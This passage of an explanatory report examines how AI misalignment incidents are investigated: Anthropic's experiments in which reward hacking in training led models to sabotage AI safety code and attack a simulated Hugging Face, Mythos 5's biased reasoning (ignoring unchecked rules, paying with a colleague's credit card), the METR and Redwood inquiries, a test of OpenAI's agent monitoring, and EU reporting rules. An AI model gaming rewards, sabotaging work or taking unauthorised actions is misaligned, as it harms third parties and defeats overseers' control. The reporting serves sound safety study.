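Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to allow those cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming scores. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, although they had not trained it to do so.

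The researchers then made one change, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the cheating alone could not explain the sabotage. The sabotage also depended on whether the model learned to cheat as something forbidden or allowed. Searching old training records could not have separated these explanations, because cheating and the wider misbehaviour rose together.

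A later experiment more closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking and placed it in a simplified simulation of the attack, with an impossible task and a message board. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

Both experiments show that training on rewarded cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI, whose models, tasks and rewards are different. The researchers also made cheating more prominent than it would normally be in training. The results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible and show that the missing experiment is feasible.

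### Anthropic's search for the cause in Mythos 5

Anthropic tried all four methods on what it calls biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It did not find a definitive root cause, but the attempt shows how the methods can give conflicting results.

The search found only mild forms of the behaviour in training. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned that it could ignore a rule because the tests would not check it. In others it looked for a loophole, guessed what the answer key contained or invented an excuse to give up. Such reasoning appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. Anthropic concludes that its training does not obviously reward this reasoning.

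That inference is reasonable for the mild forms of biased reasoning but weaker for the severe form. Mythos 5.1 showed mild biased reasoning in about 2.5% of its training episodes, slightly more than Mythos 5 did late in training. Yet it did far better on 12 scenarios designed to provoke severe cases. Each scenario was run five times and scored from 1 (best) to 10, and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. The rate of mild cases in training therefore did not predict which model would do better on the severe ones.

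One finding resembles the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation and that reckless, dishonest or destructive acts were therefore acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which were broken, making the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid with a colleague's credit card. The website was in fact simulated, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In the affected group of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, which is evidence against training having steadily strengthened the habit. Training a branch of the model without the broken tasks would be a better test.

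Anthropic did retrain the model from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, but it added more tasks designed to teach limits rather than removing a suspected cause. Some of these are ordinary tasks that Anthropic has made impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. In the earlier example, the seven honest reports would now score 1 and the break-in 0, so training would push the model towards honest reporting instead of breaking in. The average score on the 12 scenarios was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the retrained version.

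This is the best evidence in Anthropic's investigation, but it supports the proposed fix more than the proposed cause, because extra training in accepting failure could reduce biased reasoning wherever the habit came from. Anthropic also compared only one retrained version with the released model and measured reasoning in simulated scenarios, so nobody knows whether the retrained version would have published the malicious software.

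The investigation also uncovered a decision that NASA's investigators would call an organisational cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of the tasks that teach limits and one without them. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version. It had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. The company now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

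The penalty for questions should be tested separately. A model that has learned not to bother people with questions may be less inclined to ask whether a target is permitted, but the two versions differ by both changes, so comparing them cannot show how much each one mattered. The decision also resembles the one about GPT-4o, because both companies had a faint warning about behaviour and clear evidence that people liked the model.

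### What METR asked for and what it received

Only the developer has the training records, checkpoints and computing power needed for these methods, so outsiders can check its conclusions only on terms it accepts. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* sets out what such a check should involve. It is dated 28 July 2026 in METR's *Updates*, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

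According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. An inquiry should first establish what the agents did: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It should also examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which cannot be determined from records of the incident.

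Investigators looking for the root cause should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably remove the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner.

The inquiry by METR and Redwood at OpenAI, which began the day after the proposal appeared, was of the narrower kind.

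| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model that drove most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts by the last visit, with a small share of the activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions |
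| Classifiers run over training data to find similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| A judgement on whether the planned changes address the cause | The planned changes were out of scope |

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, which Redwood Research describes as covering only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. Their report is therefore not evidence for or against OpenAI's account of training, although the two appeared on the same day and readers could easily take one as support for the other.

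OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some quantitative details and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. They could describe the terms of the agreement and say whether a redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text.

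The lack of access to the model is surprising because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR use their most capable internal models for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, OpenAI had a new reason for caution after one of its models attacked another company.

### The dispute over the terms

Critics praised the investigators' work but objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and could still take credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, and suggested requiring such investigations for incidents above a certain severity. Some hoped that Congress would subpoena what METR had not seen.

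METR argues in its defence that a voluntary inquiry depends on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. They also argue that bringing in outsiders early is valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and data.

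OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations. Its own investigation was still under way during the visits, so a narrow scope also made it possible to publish something within weeks. For other checks on its findings, OpenAI points to outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and to review by an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board.

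The restrictions matter more for claims about training than for claims about the events of July. The investigators had most of the records of those events and could test how complete they were, so OpenAI's control over publication did limited damage. For training, readers have only OpenAI's own charts and statements. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict what investigators publish, but a weaker reason to restrict what they see. An outsider could check the rising curves by running a classifier over a random sample of the training episodes, without publishing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

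The influence METR admits to is harder to measure than a redaction because it leaves no mark in the text. METR is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Even if METR doesn't need their money, it needs their cooperation for its next inquiry. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because a company cannot decline its investigation.

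### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in its misconfigured evaluations. The announced terms are broader than those at OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

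If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR had listed no report from this inquiry, so nobody outside Anthropic had yet published a check on its account of Mythos 5's training.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic, separate from the inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report of August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would probably never have learned of it. METR expects different terms in future.

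A report of 5 November examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, but it shows what wide access can look like. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and Anthropic then redacted much of the result. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

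His argument is stronger for research methods than for the causes of an incident. Anthropic has published how often biased reasoning occurred at different stages of training, which suggests that a company can disclose such rates without revealing how it builds its models.

One employee each from METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, which is part of the company's response. They found several new weaknesses, according to a summary METR published on 22 October. This shows why outsiders should examine OpenAI's planned changes as well as the incident, though it does not refute the company's claim that the monitoring would have given early warning of the July attack.

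### What the EU requires after a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it.

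Under the code, a company must file its first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must describe the chain of events and provide a root-cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

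Training could count as a contributing factor, but the code does not name it among the examples. A company could describe a misleading prompt and an open internet connection, as Anthropic did in July, and plausibly claim to have met the requirement without examining any training runs. The code also lets the company write the analysis itself and does not require it to publish the analysis. The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to request documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help. Those experts could ask for the checkpoints and training records that METR did not get at OpenAI, and the company could not set the terms.
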